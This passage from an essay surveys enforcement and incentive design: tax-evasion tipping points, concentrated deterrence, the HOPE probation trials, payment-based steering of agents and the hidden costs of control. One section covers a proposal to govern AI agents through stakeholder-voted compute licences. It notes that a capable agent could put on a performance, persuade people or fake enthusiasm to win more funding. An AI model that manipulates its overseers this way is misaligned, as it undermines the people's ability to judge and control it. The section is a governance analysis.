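A larger budget helps up to a point. In the version of the model where some people start evading spontaneously, a budget 50% above the threshold still takes 87 years to bring evasion from 84% to below 5%.

These times shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they depend on assumed rates at which people imitate each other and give up evading. Meacci and colleagues took those rates from an earlier theoretical model and did not estimate them from tax records. If people copied each other faster, recovery would be faster. It is a more robust result that barely exceeding the threshold gives up most of the benefit. All the calculations hold the policy constant, and an authority that spent heavily for a few years and then cut back might do considerably better.

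### A fixed budget and a fixed number of punishments

In the model of Meacci and colleagues, hysteresis disappears if the law guarantees the authority a fixed sum regardless of revenue. Each evader then faces the same risk at every level of compliance, so a fall in compliance no longer makes evasion more attractive. A sum large enough to stop evasion spreading when everyone pays is also large enough at any other level. The guarantee might be hard to keep, because if compliance fell to 15%, a sum that took 2.25% of revenue at full compliance would take 15% of it.

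The result also depends on what the money buys. In a population of 1,000 with a detection risk of 2.25% a year, ten evaders produce about one detection every four years, while 850 produce about 19 a year. In the model, the same fixed budget covers both cases. That is reasonable if the main expense is random audits, which cost much the same whatever they find, but less so if it is what follows detection, such as court hearings or jail.

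Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, start from the second case. Their enforcer has a fixed capacity to punish and must ration it among violators. Suppose the manager of the same 100 agents, with their gain of 10 and maximum penalty of 50, sees every violation but can punish only ten violators a period, chosen at random. A lone violator is certain to lose 50. If all 100 violate, each has a 10% chance of punishment and expects to lose 5, which is less than the gain. Universal compliance and universal violation are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the tipping point is at 50 violators.

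A fixed capacity to punish produces hysteresis here. One punishment a period is enough to deter anyone from being the first to violate, but once everyone violates, the manager needs capacity for 20 punishments a period.

The two models disagree because they hold different things fixed. In Meacci and colleagues' model, a fixed budget fixes each evader's risk, so the number of sanctions rises with the number of evaders, whereas Kleiman and Kilmer fix the number of sanctions, so each violator's risk falls as violations spread. Many tax authorities probably face a mix of these conditions, with computers that flag thousands of suspicious returns and a legal department that can pursue a few hundred. Protecting their budgets from falls in revenue would help but would not remove the tipping point.

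Kleiman also drew encouraging conclusions, which he explained to general readers in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). A temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it tips the system back to compliance. More capacity can even mean less punishment, because a threat that everyone believes seldom has to be carried out. In the example, a manager with 10 punishments uses all 10 every period after a collapse, while one with 20 soon uses none.

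### Concentrating the threat

A manager that can't get more capacity can still change how it chooses whom to punish. Suppose it can punish only ten of its 100 agents, which is too few to deter anyone if it picks violators at random. It instead numbers the agents from 1 to 100 and announces that it will punish the lowest-numbered violators first. Agents 1 to 10 are then certain to be punished if they violate, so they comply. Agents 11 to 20 can foresee this and know that they are next in line, so they comply too. The same reasoning applies to each group up to agent 100, so everyone complies and the manager never uses its ten punishments.

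Harrington's regulator also concentrates enforcement, but on plants with bad records. Here the order can be arbitrary, as long as everyone knows and believes it. Kleiman and Kilmer found that concentrating sanctions takes less punishment to tip the system than applying them at random, especially if warnings come first. A warning gives people a chance to comply before the manager uses any of its capacity.

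The chain of reasoning is a weak point because agent 100 has to trust that 99 others have worked it out. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) notes that people in laboratory experiments seldom think more than two or three steps ahead about what others will do. It proposes threatening one small group at a time, so that nobody has to predict what anyone else will do. When members of the group pay, the authority uses the capacity it had set aside for them to threaten the next people on the list.

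They tested this in 2021 in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, on 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes and municipal charges. The district could garnish debtors' bank accounts, meaning take the debt directly from them, but it could manage only about 400 garnishments a month. Half the taxpayers, chosen at random, went through the usual process. The district notified them all at once, sent most of them a legal writ, and after some months garnished mainly the largest debtors.

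The district ranked the other half by how much it expected to collect from them. The top 400 received a deadline for avoiding garnishment, six weeks away on average. The next 400 had 12 weeks, and everyone else learned only what they owed and that they might move up the list. Over five months, the ranked half paid 9.2% more than the unranked half. The district carried out almost the same number of garnishments in each, 533 and 531, and sent the ranked half about a third as many notices and writs. A few large payments inflate the difference, which is about 7.5% after correcting for them.

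The trial also exposed a delay that the theory had left out. People take time to pay even after they decide to, and the capacity to collect from them by force sits idle while they do. Kapon and colleagues give the example of a city that can collect by force from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay within ten days, 100 have paid after 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time, the threat is less credible and perhaps only 60% pay, but 150 have still paid after 50 days, and the city can collect by force from the 20 who refuse in each round. The district in Lima therefore issued about twice as many threats as it could have carried out at once, and it had to carry out far fewer than it had capacity for.

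The trial is good evidence that concentrated threats collect more money for the same effort, but weaker evidence about tipping points. Jesús María already collected most of its taxes eventually, so there was no collapse to reverse. An ordinary legal writ also raised payments about as much as a place in the top group, even though the district rarely followed writs up. If people respond that strongly to threats that are rarely carried out, they are not weighing the true odds as the theory requires.

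### Probation in Hawaii

The best-known application of Kleiman and Kilmer's idea was to probation, which lets people convicted of a crime stay out of prison on conditions such as not using drugs. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, describe how violations can lead to more violations. Probation officers have time to report only some violations, and courts have time to hear only some of the reports, so each violator is less likely to be sanctioned when more probationers break the rules.

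In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started a programme called HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). The judge warned each probationer at an initial hearing that every violation would have consequences. Probationers then had to phone a hotline every weekday morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. New participants had about six random tests a month, compared with one scheduled test under ordinary probation. Anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment usually saw the judge within 72 hours and spent a few days in jail.

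The programme both concentrated the court's capacity and increased it. Officers used to let violations accumulate, then write a long report asking the judge to send the person to prison. HOPE replaced the report with a two-page form, and hearings averaged less than seven minutes. Even so, the court could not have treated every probationer in Honolulu this way at the start, when violations were common. It began with about 35 people and expanded to 1,500 over about four years, as earlier participants came to need less attention. Hawken and Kleiman argue that any such programme therefore has to start small.

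A randomised trial began in 2007 with 493 probationers whom their officers considered likely to fail. Bulman reports in *Hawaii HOPE* that after a year, 21% of the HOPE group had new arrests, against 47% of those on ordinary probation. In the HOPE group, 13% of drug tests were positive, against 46% in the other. Judges revoked probation for 7% of the HOPE group and 15% of the others, and the HOPE group received about half as many days of incarceration. The HOPE group therefore had both less crime and less punishment, as Kleiman and Kilmer had predicted. Kleiman was also one of the two evaluators, which made an independent replication more important than usual.

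*HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) extended the trial's follow-up to more than six years. HOPE probationers still committed fewer new crimes, but the gap had narrowed, and drug offences accounted for most of what remained. Probationers estimated their risk of punishment as higher than their officers did, and the officers' estimates were higher than the actual risk. HOPE's reputation for certain punishment had outlasted some of the certainty, which reduces the enforcement needed to deter probationers for as long as they don't notice.

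### The replication

The federal government then paid for a larger trial of the same design, using a different team of researchers, with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that police re-arrested 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of those on ordinary probation. Courts revoked probation for 25% of the HOPE group and 22% of the others, and reconvicted 28% and 26%. None of these differences was statistically significant. But HOPE probationers averaged more new convictions, 0.50 each against 0.3 for the others, a significant difference according to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's website for rating such programmes.

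Poor implementation doesn't seem to be the reason, because the four sites generally followed the model closely. HOPE also didn't save money in the replication. Hawken and Kleiman had estimated that in Hawaii it cost about $1,400 more per participant per year than ordinary probation and saved over $6,000 in incarceration. The *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018) found that in the replication, the median cost over six months was significantly higher for HOPE than for ordinary probation.

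HOPE improved some behaviour. 30% of its probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44% of the comparison group, and it had some favourable effects on drug use. Yet 89% of the HOPE group committed at least one violation, compared with 82% of the comparison group. Some of that difference must be because HOPE probationers were tested more often. But the theory depends on violations falling far enough to free up enforcement capacity for the next group, and little capacity is freed when nine in ten participants still commit violations.

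Kleiman and Kilmer's argument requires that potential offenders be "sufficiently deterrable". The replication suggests that many probationers are not, at least judging by arrests and convictions. Ordinary probation may also have already been better in the four sites than in Honolulu, which would leave less to gain. The researchers stress that the results depend on what HOPE replaces. If either explanation is right, Hawaii's results are a poor guide to what a typical court should expect.

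Neither trial directly tested the tipping point, which is a property of the whole caseload. Both compared individuals who faced certain sanctions with individuals who did not. A direct test would give extra capacity to some courts but not others, withdraw it after a year or two, and check whether violations stayed low.

### Too many enforcers

In all these models, more enforcement never reduces compliance, and the only argument against it is the expense. *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (Vilela Mendes, 2025) describes a model in which the expense itself causes collapse. The model, which goes back to *Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities* (Vilela Mendes and Aguirre, 2009), has three types of people. Some work and help punish shirkers, others shirk when they can get away with it, and the authorities only monitor and punish. All three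 share what the workers produce, and types that do better become more common.

Without authorities, the group prospers while it is small. As it grows, its members can no longer monitor each other, shirking spreads, and output collapses. If authorities then appear but can never make up more than 20% of the group, shirking declines and output recovers. Without that limit, the number of authorities keeps growing. Once they have suppressed shirking, they have almost nothing to do but still receive their share, so theirs becomes the most attractive position. Since they produce nothing, output eventually falls to zero. Output also falls to zero if their number stays below the limit but their share of the goods keeps rising.

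In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, inspectors disappear when violations become rare because they earn their living from catching violators. In Vilela Mendes's model, authorities multiply when violations are rare because they earn a share of output whether or not they catch anyone. The simulations use illustrative numbers, and in reality somebody usually decides how many inspectors to hire. But where enforcers influence their own budget, suppressing violations gives them no reason to shrink it.

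## Designers who can only promise payments or restrict contracts

Pollution regulators and tax authorities can punish, but many managers cannot, because someone else sets the rules their agents act under. A network administrator usually has to accept the existing communication protocol, and a broker cannot rewrite the rules of an auction house. In *K-Implementation* (2011; preliminary version 2003), Monderer and Tennenholtz ask what such an outsider can achieve just by promising to pay agents, by amounts that may depend on what all of them do. The outsider cannot forbid an action, force anyone to act or take anyone's money.

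### The price of an outcome

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents never choose a dominated action. One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better. If the manager's promises make the desired action dominate every alternative, each agent will take it without having to guess what the others will do. A *k-implementation* is a set of promises that achieves this while the manager actually pays out no more than k.

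The lowest possible k for a single outcome is

k = the sum, over all agents, of the most each could gain by being the only one to deviate.

The proof starts from the case where everyone else does what the manager wants. Each agent must then be at least as well off joining them as deviating. The manager can't fine a deviation, so it must pay each agent at least what that agent would gain by deviating. Everyone does comply in the end, so the manager has to make these payments, and the total can't be lower than the sum of those gains. That sum is also enough, because the manager pays nothing for promises that apply only when somebody else deviates. An agent may need a much larger promise to comply in that case, but the case never arises.

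In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent could gain 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so the manager must pay 2 to each, or 4 in total, for mutual cooperation. A flat promise of 2 to anyone who cooperates is enough. Against a cooperator, an agent then gets 5 either way, and against a defector it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A manager who could fine defectors slightly more than 2 would get the same result without paying or collecting anything, so this manager pays the 4 because it cannot punish.

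If the agents only need to coordinate, the price can be zero. Suppose two agents each choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing a server halves these payoffs to 3 and 2. The agents do best on different servers, but neither knows which one the other will pick. The manager promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and the slow one is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). The agents therefore choose different servers, and the manager owes neither payment.

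This works because the outcome was already a Nash equilibrium. Neither agent could gain by deviating alone, so every term in the sum is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the outcomes a manager can implement at no cost are exactly the Nash equilibria. A manager whose promises are believed but who has no money to spend can therefore only choose among existing equilibria.

### Promises that never fall due

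This works only if the agents believe the manager. Suppose they think it would keep its promises with probability q. If both agents chose the slow server, agent 2 would expect 2 + 10q, compared with 6 for switching to the fast one. The slow server therefore remains the better choice in every case only if q is at least 40%. A promise of 20 would lower the required q to 20%, but only if the agents think the manager has 20 to pay. If its promises never fall due, the manager also has no chance to show that it keeps them.

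The manager may also have to pay out on promises that were meant never to fall due. The two agents could agree to both use the fast server, collect the promised 10 and split it, which would give them 16 in total instead of the 10 they get by using different servers. The manager would also owe the 10 if the slow server broke down and both agents ended up on the fast one. Monderer and Tennenholtz raise collusion, system failures and competing promises from several outsiders as unsolved problems.

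When an agent has private information, a manager may be unable to get the outcome it wants, however much it promises to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe an agent who knows which of two situations holds, and a manager who wants the agent to choose action U in the first and D in the second. In the first situation, U can yield 7 less than D, so the manager must promise at least 7 more for U than for D. In the second, U can yield 1 more than D, so the manager must promise at least 1 more for D than for U. The manager cannot meet both requirements because it sees only the action and so has to make the same promises in both situations.

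### Steering agents who learn

The agents in these examples work out the best action and choose it once. Many agents, especially software, instead learn by trial over many rounds. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that agents have *no regret* in the long run, meaning that their average payoff eventually matches what they would have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout. With typical learning algorithms, the total shortfall after T rounds is about √T, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The manager can again only pay the agents, and it wants to move them to an equilibrium of its choice.

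No fixed total budget is enough, however large. Suppose two firms use an old technical standard and would both prefer a new one if they switched together. In most rounds neither firm can gain by switching alone, so staying is not a mistake. The manager can change that in any round by offering a firm enough to switch alone, but the firms can then respond in a way that collects a substantial payment. A fixed budget covers only a limited number of such payments. No-regret learners may still make a slowly growing number of mistakes, so the firms can keep the old standard in all the other rounds.

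But the total payment can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average payment falls towards zero. In games where all agents choose simultaneously, once per round, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the manager pays a small bonus α to each agent who takes the target action, plus 1 if any other agent has deviated. The target action is then better than any alternative by at least α, whatever the others do.

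An agent loses at least the bonus α each time it deviates, so if its regret averages r per round, it can deviate in at most a fraction r/α of rounds. The manager's average payment to an agent is at most the bonus plus compensation for the other agents' deviations, which is roughly α + r/α with two agents. Raising the bonus increases the first term but reduces the second, and the sum is smallest when α is near √r. Since r shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, the average payment shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4).

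The guaranteed limit on the average payment falls slowly. Sixteen times as many rounds halve it and multiply the limit on the total by eight. For two agents with a regret of exactly √T, Zhang and colleagues' formula guarantees that, over a million rounds, the manager pays each agent at most 0.18 a round on average and the agents miss the target in at most 9% of rounds. No single payment needs to exceed 2.

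When agents move in sequence, a constant cap on payments per round still suffices if the manager sees each agent's full plan, including what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap works in every game when the manager sees only the moves the agents actually made.

The proof uses a group of n hunters. In most rounds a single hunter acts alone and does best by taking a hare. Once in every n + 1 rounds, on average, there is a joint hunt, which gives a high reward only if everyone chooses the stag. Hunters cannot tell which kind of round they are in, and everyone is better off if they all always choose the stag. To get the first hunter to switch to the stag, the manager could pay for choosing it when alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. It could instead pay a hunter who opens a joint hunt by choosing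 the stag when the next hunter then chooses the hare. That payment stops once everyone cooperates, but the event is so rare that the payment must exceed n/2 to have any effect, which is more than any cap allows once there are enough hunters.

Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, but halving the guaranteed average payment then takes 256 times as many rounds. These are worst-case results, and steering may be easier in practice. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues simulated with one standard learning algorithm, a cap of 8 or less brought the agents to the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

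The manager also has to know what the agents want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the manager can learn this through the payments. It keeps shifting payments between actions to hold down the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to raise it. On average, the payments settle where they exactly offset the agent's preferences. If the average payment for action B ends up 0.3 higher than for action A, the agent prefers A by 0.3. Simply raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it fails, because a learner's choices depend on its whole history, and one that has done well so far can ignore a new offer for a long time.

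They also consider payments that never fade. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the manager would have to pay learners the full 4 every round to sustain it. This makes sense only if the manager values cooperation at more than 4 a round. In the long run, a manager who doesn't initially know the agents' payoffs can do as well on average as one who knows them from the start and uses the best permanent payments.

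### Limiting what a delegate may offer

Some managers deal with agents only through a delegate. A legislature leaves purchasing to an agency, and some governments provide health cover through private insurers. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) models a manager whose only tool is a list of *menus*, or sets of contracts, that a delegate may offer. The delegate, who knows something the manager doesn't, chooses a menu from the list. The agent, who also has private information, then picks a contract from that menu or walks away.

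To measure what the manager loses by delegating, Thereze and Vaidya compare this manager with a central one who can talk to both parties and set the terms itself. The central manager has to satisfy each party's incentive and participation constraints only on average, given what that party believes about the other. Under delegation, this is still true for the delegate, but the agent must be willing to take part and choose honestly no matter what the delegate knows. Thereze and Vaidya prove that a manager who delegates can achieve exactly the outcomes that meet these conditions.

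The agent's conditions are stricter because the delegate's choice of menu reveals what the delegate knows. Suppose the manager wants terms under which a supplier gains 4 when the purchasing agency's need is urgent and loses 2 when it isn't, with equal odds. A central manager can sign the supplier up before revealing which case holds, since the supplier gains 1 on average. But a supplier who can infer the urgency from the delegate's menu will refuse whenever it would lose 2. This difference depends on restricting the delegate to menus, because a delegate who could use a more elaborate procedure to hide its information until the supplier had committed could achieve anything the central manager could.

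The loss from delegation can be severe. Suppose two partners own a firm and want it to go to whichever values it more. If their valuations come from the same distribution and neither owns more than three quarters of the firm, a central manager can always arrange this without a subsidy. But when one partner has to make the offers to the other, no list of permitted menus can achieve this, however they divide the shares. If the manager owned the firm at the outset, delegation would cause no loss, because neither partner would have a share to give up.

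### A spending cap for a procurement agency

Thereze and Vaidya apply the theorem to an organisation whose purchasing division buys from a supplier with unknown costs. The division knows how useful the purchase is, but it is too willing to spend because it values each unit more than the organisation does. This gap never shrinks as the division's value rises. Under a common regularity condition on how those values vary, the best rule is to let the division offer any menu it likes, as long as its expected spending stays below a cap.

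A simplified example shows where to set the cap. Suppose a unit is worth between 0 and 90 to the division, with every value equally likely, and 80% as much to the organisation. The supplier's costs are known and rise with each unit, so that the 45th unit costs 45 and the 60th costs 60. A division that values units at 45 each buys 45 of them, although the organisation would prefer 36. The best cap is about 1,800, the total cost of 60 units. It binds when the division values a unit at between 60 and 90. The division's average value in that range is 75, so a unit is worth 60 on average to the organisation, which equals the cost of the 60th unit.

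Below the cap, the organisation tolerates some overspending because it cannot tell how much the division needs. It also leaves the division free to bargain with the supplier, because the organisation and the division both want to buy any given amount as cheaply as possible and disagree only about how much to buy. A limit on the quantity in each contract could interfere with this bargaining, but a limit on expected spending does not.

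If checking whole menus is impractical, the organisation can publish a maximum price for each quantity and allow any offer below it. Thereze and Vaidya show that this works as well as checking whole menus in a more specific version of the model, where high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones. Otherwise, a division that wants to spend more may drop some contracts from its menu to push suppliers towards larger quantities.

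### Budgets as rewards

The spending cap suits a delegate who dislikes spending, though less than it should. Many public agencies want larger budgets. Antić and Iaryczower (2020), in *Beyond Delegation*, study an agency that always wants more money and also wants policy closer to its own preferences. In one of their examples, a bailout during a financial crisis, the Treasury knows better than Congress how to divide the money between small and large firms, but it favours the large ones.

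In standard models without a budget, Congress does best to let the agency choose freely within limits. Antić and Iaryczower show that this is no longer true when a policy's effect depends on its funding. In that case, Congress can give the Treasury a reason to be honest by reducing total funding as the Treasury asks for a larger share for large firms.

Suppose the right share for large firms is the one Congress would choose if it had the Treasury's information, and the Treasury always wants a share 20 percentage points higher. The Treasury dislikes missing its preferred share by 20 points as much as losing $2 billion, and missing it by 10 points as much as losing $0.5 billion. Congress promises to adopt whatever share the Treasury reports as right, but to reduce the total from $100 billion by $2 billion for every 10 points that go to large firms. If the right share is 50%, an honest report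 brings $90 billion, which is worth $88 billion to the Treasury because the share is 20 points below the one it wants. Claiming 60% brings $88 billion, worth $87.5 billion. Claiming 70% brings the share it wants but only $86 billion, so the Treasury does best by reporting honestly.

Congress also dislikes large swings in the total, so under the best scheme it compromises on the split too. When small firms need most of the help, large firms get more than Congress would like, and the total is also larger. When large firms need most of the help, both their share and the total are smaller than either side wants. The exact pattern depends on the formulas used for the two sides' preferences, but the logic of trading money for policy applies more generally.

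The scheme requires strong commitment from Congress. Once the Treasury has truthfully reported that large firms need rescuing, both sides would prefer a bigger bailout, but Congress has to refuse it. If the Treasury expects Congress to give in, it has less reason to report honestly. The procurement cap is easier to maintain. When the division reaches it, the organisation learns only that units are worth more than 60 to the division, and on average it would gain nothing by allowing one more. The organisation would find it harder to keep its promise not to interfere with smaller purchases, because when it sees an order for 45 units, it can work out that it would have preferred 36.

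### Letting stakeholders fund an AI agent

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose to govern AI agents through a budget of computing power. An agent can run only while it holds a signed licence for a limited amount of computation, and the hardware enforces this limit. The people the agent affects decide each period whether it gets a licence. The proposal is a mathematical model, without experiments.

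Each person receives an allotment of a special currency and can spend it for or against the agent. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions, a formula taken from *quadratic funding*, a method for financing public projects. Five supporters who give 4 each count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for 36. The agent can run even though the objector gave more than the supporters' total of 20, because the result depends on the number of contributors as well as the amount they give.

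The agent needs a larger lead to start than to continue. If it needs 50 to start and 20 to continue, the lead of 64 in this example is enough to start. If one supporter then withdraws, support falls to 64 and the lead to 28, so the agent keeps running, although a lead of 28 would have been too small to start it. If a second withdraws, the sides are level at 36 and the agent stops. A larger lead gives the agent more computation, up to a safety ceiling that outside evaluations determine and no contribution can raise. The company that deploys the agent also posts a bond, which goes to objectors if a review finds that the agent harmed them.

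Chandra and colleagues recommend this only for agents with an identifiable community of users, largely reversible effects and results that someone can check, such as an agent that allocates power on a municipal grid. They rule out weapons and general-purpose chatbots. They also doubt that companies would adopt it voluntarily, since it lets outsiders shut down their product. As an inducement, they propose capping legal liability at the amount of the bond while the agent stays within its licence.

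The formula requires knowing who is contributing. If the objector could pose as nine people giving 4 each, the same 36 would count for 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that a separate system verifies that each contributor is a different human being.

They do not claim to have solved the harder problem that the agent may sway the real people who fund it. The agent has no currency of its own, but people judge it largely by its past behaviour. A capable agent could put on a good performance for them, persuade them directly or create an appearance of popular enthusiasm, and then receive computing power from the votes it had influenced. One more supporter giving 4 would raise its support from 100 to 144. The theory of public projects has no ready answer, because the projects it deals with, such as bridges, cannot influence the people who fund them.

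Their main safeguard is to base compensation on verified outcomes instead of opinions. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computation it used, but it takes something like an audit or a court case to determine whether the model did harm. If that process is weak, contributors have to rely more on their impression of the agent, and the agent has more to gain by manipulating that impression.

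## The hidden-costs-of-control experiment

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a laboratory game in which setting a minimum standard backfired. Many agents who were willing to give more than the minimum gave less once the manager imposed it. The models so far would not predict this, because their agents care about a rule only for how it affects their payoffs. If that were always true, a manager could never lose by setting a minimum that was free to enforce, since the least willing agents would give more and the rest would carry on as before.

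### The game

The agent starts with 120 units of money and the manager with none. The agent chooses how many units, x, to transfer, and the experimenters double them, so the agent ends up with 120 − x and the manager with 2x. A transfer of 40 leaves each of them with 80.

Before the agent chooses, the manager decides whether to impose a minimum transfer. If the minimum is 10, the agent can transfer any whole number from 10 to 120 when the manager imposes it, and from 0 to 120 otherwise. Imposing the minimum costs the manager nothing, and the agent cannot get around it. Each agent states two transfers in advance, one for each decision the manager might make, so the experimenters can see how the same person responds to both.

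A purely selfish agent gives 0 when free and 10 when controlled. An agent who would like to give 30 has no obvious reason to change, because the minimum rules out only transfers below 10.

Falk and Kosfeld tried minimums of 5, 10 and 20 with separate groups. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) calculated the confidence intervals in the last column from the original data.

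| Minimum | Average transfer when free | Average transfer when controlled | Loss from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 12.9 (8.5 to 17.4) |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.2) |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 1.3 (−3.1 to 5.7) |

A minimum of 5 halved the average transfer. A minimum of 10 reduced it less, and with a minimum of 20 the manager received about as much as with no minimum. With the minimum at 10, 57% of agents gave less when controlled and 25% gave more. Most managers seem to have expected this kind of response, since only 29% imposed that minimum.

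### When control pays

Control raises the transfers of reluctant agents, who would otherwise give less than the minimum, and lowers the transfers of control-averse agents. Let s be the share of agents who are reluctant and e the average extra amount that control extracts from each of them. Let a be the share who are control-averse and w the average amount that each of them withholds. Control pays when

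s × e > a × w.

Burdin and colleagues ran the game with 38 pairs of American students and a minimum of 10. Reluctant agents, 37% of the total, gave an average of 1.9 when free and 11.6 when controlled, a gain of 9.7. Control-averse agents, 42% of the total, gave an average of 36.2 when free and 18.8 when controlled, a loss of 17.4. The other 21% gave the same amount either way. For every 100 agents, control therefore brought in about 360 units and lost about 730. At these amounts, the manager would need about 1.8 reluctant agents for every control-averse one to break even.

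A higher minimum helps the manager by making reluctant agents give more. If control-averse agents withheld 17.4 whatever the minimum, this manager would break even at a minimum of about 20, roughly where Falk and Kosfeld's managers broke even. A higher minimum also limits how far control-averse agents can cut back. At a minimum of 40, the manager would get at least an equal split from everyone, so would have no financial reason to worry about how they felt.

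In this game, control aversion is mainly a problem for managers with weak authority. A manager who can demand only a little gets little from reluctant agents and still discourages willing ones. The problem would also shrink if the manager could tell the two apart. Harrington's regulator aims its inspections at plants with bad records, so operators of plants with clean records have little reason to take offence. Falk and Kosfeld's managers had to decide without knowing anything about their agents.

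### Distrust, gratitude and autonomy

Falk and Kosfeld's explanation is that control signals distrust. An agent who was going to give 30 learns from the minimum that the manager expected much less. The agent may resent the suspicion or conclude that 10 is all the manager hopes for. When Falk and Kosfeld asked control-averse agents how they perceived control, the most common answers were distrust and a lack of autonomy.

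These two answers have different implications for a manager. Psychologists in the tradition of Edward Deci and Richard Ryan hold that people have a basic need for autonomy. If that explains the result, a restriction should demotivate agents whoever imposes it. If agents are instead responding to the manager's attitude, it matters who imposed the restriction and why. They might be punishing a manager who distrusts them, or rewarding one who could have controlled them but chose not to. The original experiment could not separate these motives.

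Burdin and colleagues separated these motives by letting a third person, who received a flat $5 and had no stake in the transfer, decide whether to control the agent. An agent who wants autonomy should still give less when controlled. But because the manager no longer makes the choice, controlled transfers should rise if agents had been punishing distrust, and free transfers should fall if they had been rewarding trust.

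| Who decides on the minimum | Average transfer when free | Average transfer when controlled | Agents who gave less when controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 21.2 | 17.5 | 16 of 38 |
| A third person | 12.9 | 18.0 | 2 of 53 |

Transfers from uncontrolled agents fell, while those from controlled agents hardly changed, which suggests that agents were rewarding trust. In the ordinary game, control-averse agents still gave nearly twice the minimum when controlled, which also looks more like withholding a favour than taking revenge.

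The evidence against autonomy as the explanation is stronger than the evidence for gratitude over resentment, because the fall in free transfers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Burdin and colleagues also gave agents a psychological questionnaire, and those who scored high on desire for autonomy were no more likely than others to give less under control. The laboratory experiment *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* likewise found that people react worse to control by their direct superior than by someone further up, which is consistent with their taking it personally.

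Another explanation, from the economist Dirk Sliwka, is that agents want to behave as others do and take the manager's trust as a sign that most people behave well. Burdin and colleagues think this explanation fits their results less well than reciprocity does. Agents would presumably also infer something about how others behave from a third person's decision to impose a minimum, yet almost nobody gave less in response.

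Autonomy may still matter at work, because real restrictions go further than the minimum in the game. That minimum removes only the options of giving 0 to 9, which generous agents did not want. Burdin and colleagues calculate from a European survey that 57% of employees without supervisory duties cannot choose at least one of the order, speed and method of their work. But people do not always want to decide for themselves. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) offered people a menu of investments and found that they were more willing to let someone else choose if they had to think about the choice.

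If agents reward trust, a manager gains by keeping the power to control and leaving it unused. In Burdin and colleagues' experiment, managers who did this received the most, though the difference from managers who imposed the minimum was not statistically significant. Managers received the least when somebody else had the power and left it unused. A manager who is legally barred from inspecting may therefore get little credit for not inspecting, and one who hands inspection to an outside auditor gives up the chance to earn that credit.

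Agents met their manager only once in this experiment, so it does not show whether their gratitude would last if the same manager went years without using the power to control them. By then, agents might take their freedom for granted.

### The replications

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the game with a minimum of 10 in a note also titled *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Many agents again gave less under control, but the loss was no more than what control gained from the others, and most managers chose to control. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions of the game with the low and medium minimums, using 476 students from different pools. The results largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine control.

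The mix of agents explains much of the disagreement. In the original experiment with a minimum of 10, 57% of agents gave less under control and 25% gave more. In Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' repetitions, by Burdin and colleagues' account, between 41% and 45% gave less and between 39% and 60% gave more. The repetitions still included many control-averse agents, but they had many more agents than the original who gave almost nothing unless they had to. Managers in those sessions apparently expected this, as between 57% and 83% of them imposed the minimum.

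The later results do not rule out a loss from control, however. In Burdin and colleagues' run, control lowered the average transfer by 3.8, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 8.2. The interval includes both zero and the 5.5 that Falk and Kosfeld found, so the sample of 38 agents was too small to tell a failed replication from a successful one.

After the game, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave their students Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about motivation in imaginary jobs. The students' answers resembled those in the original study, although their behaviour in the game did not. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 students, who all received the same flat fee whatever they chose. This time, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

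A likely reason is that generosity costs agents nothing when no money is at stake. They can promise a large transfer to a manager who trusts them and withhold it from one who controls them. Employees also lose nothing when they say in a survey that monitoring would make them work less, so such surveys probably overstate how much monitoring would reduce effort.

### East and West Germany

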